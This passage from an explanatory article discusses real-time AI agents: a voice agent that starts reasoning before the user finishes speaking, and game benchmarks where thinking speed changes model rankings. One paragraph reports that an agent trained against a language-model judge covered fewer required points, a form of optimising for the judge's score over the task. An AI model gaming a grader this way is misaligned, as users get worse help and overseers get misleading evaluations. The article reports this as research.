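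In conversation, a model can think while the other person talks. In *Never Stop Thinking*, Li and Shi (2026) built a voice agent that starts reasoning before the user finishes the question. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 finished thinking before the question ended on 52% of 93 school arithmetic problems. Across 20 spoken exchanges, the method cut the average wait by 19%, and by about half when the user gave the key detail early, such as the city in a question about the weather. Li and Shi calculated these savings from the timings of separate components, so a running product might do better or worse.

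The extra thinking didn't always make the agent more helpful. When the researchers trained it to score well with another language model acting as judge, it said less aloud while thinking and covered fewer of the required points. The share of tasks it completed rose from 48% to about 73% when they rewarded checkable results instead. Li works at Pine AI, a company that makes such agents.

### From games to competition between real systems

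The researchers in each of these studies chose how fast the environment changes. In the games of Wen and colleagues, halving the time per step from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 changed the winner. The results show that model rankings on tests that pause while the model thinks can reverse when the clock keeps running. They don't show which ranking would hold in a real market, negotiation or cyberattack, because that depends on how often decisions come up and how quickly they expire.

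The games also favour speed because most involve many small moves of similar value, and in several a bad move is little worse than a missed chance. By contrast, a company responding to a security breach may have nothing to decide for hours and then face a single choice it can't undo, such as shutting down its servers. In terms of the opening example, k is large and there are few decisions, both of which favour the slow agent.

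Pan and colleagues also simplified perception by giving every model a written description of the game and a list of legal moves. A real system may first have to read a screen or interpret speech, which adds delay and errors.

Faster hardware would remove the slow agent's disadvantage in one kind of contest but not the other. If both agents in the opening example became ten times faster but still had only 30 decisions to make each minute, the slow one could make all 30 at 90% accuracy, and it would win however heavily mistakes were penalized. But if the two agents were opponents and every move created a new situation for the other to answer, the fast one would still make ten moves for each of the slow one's.
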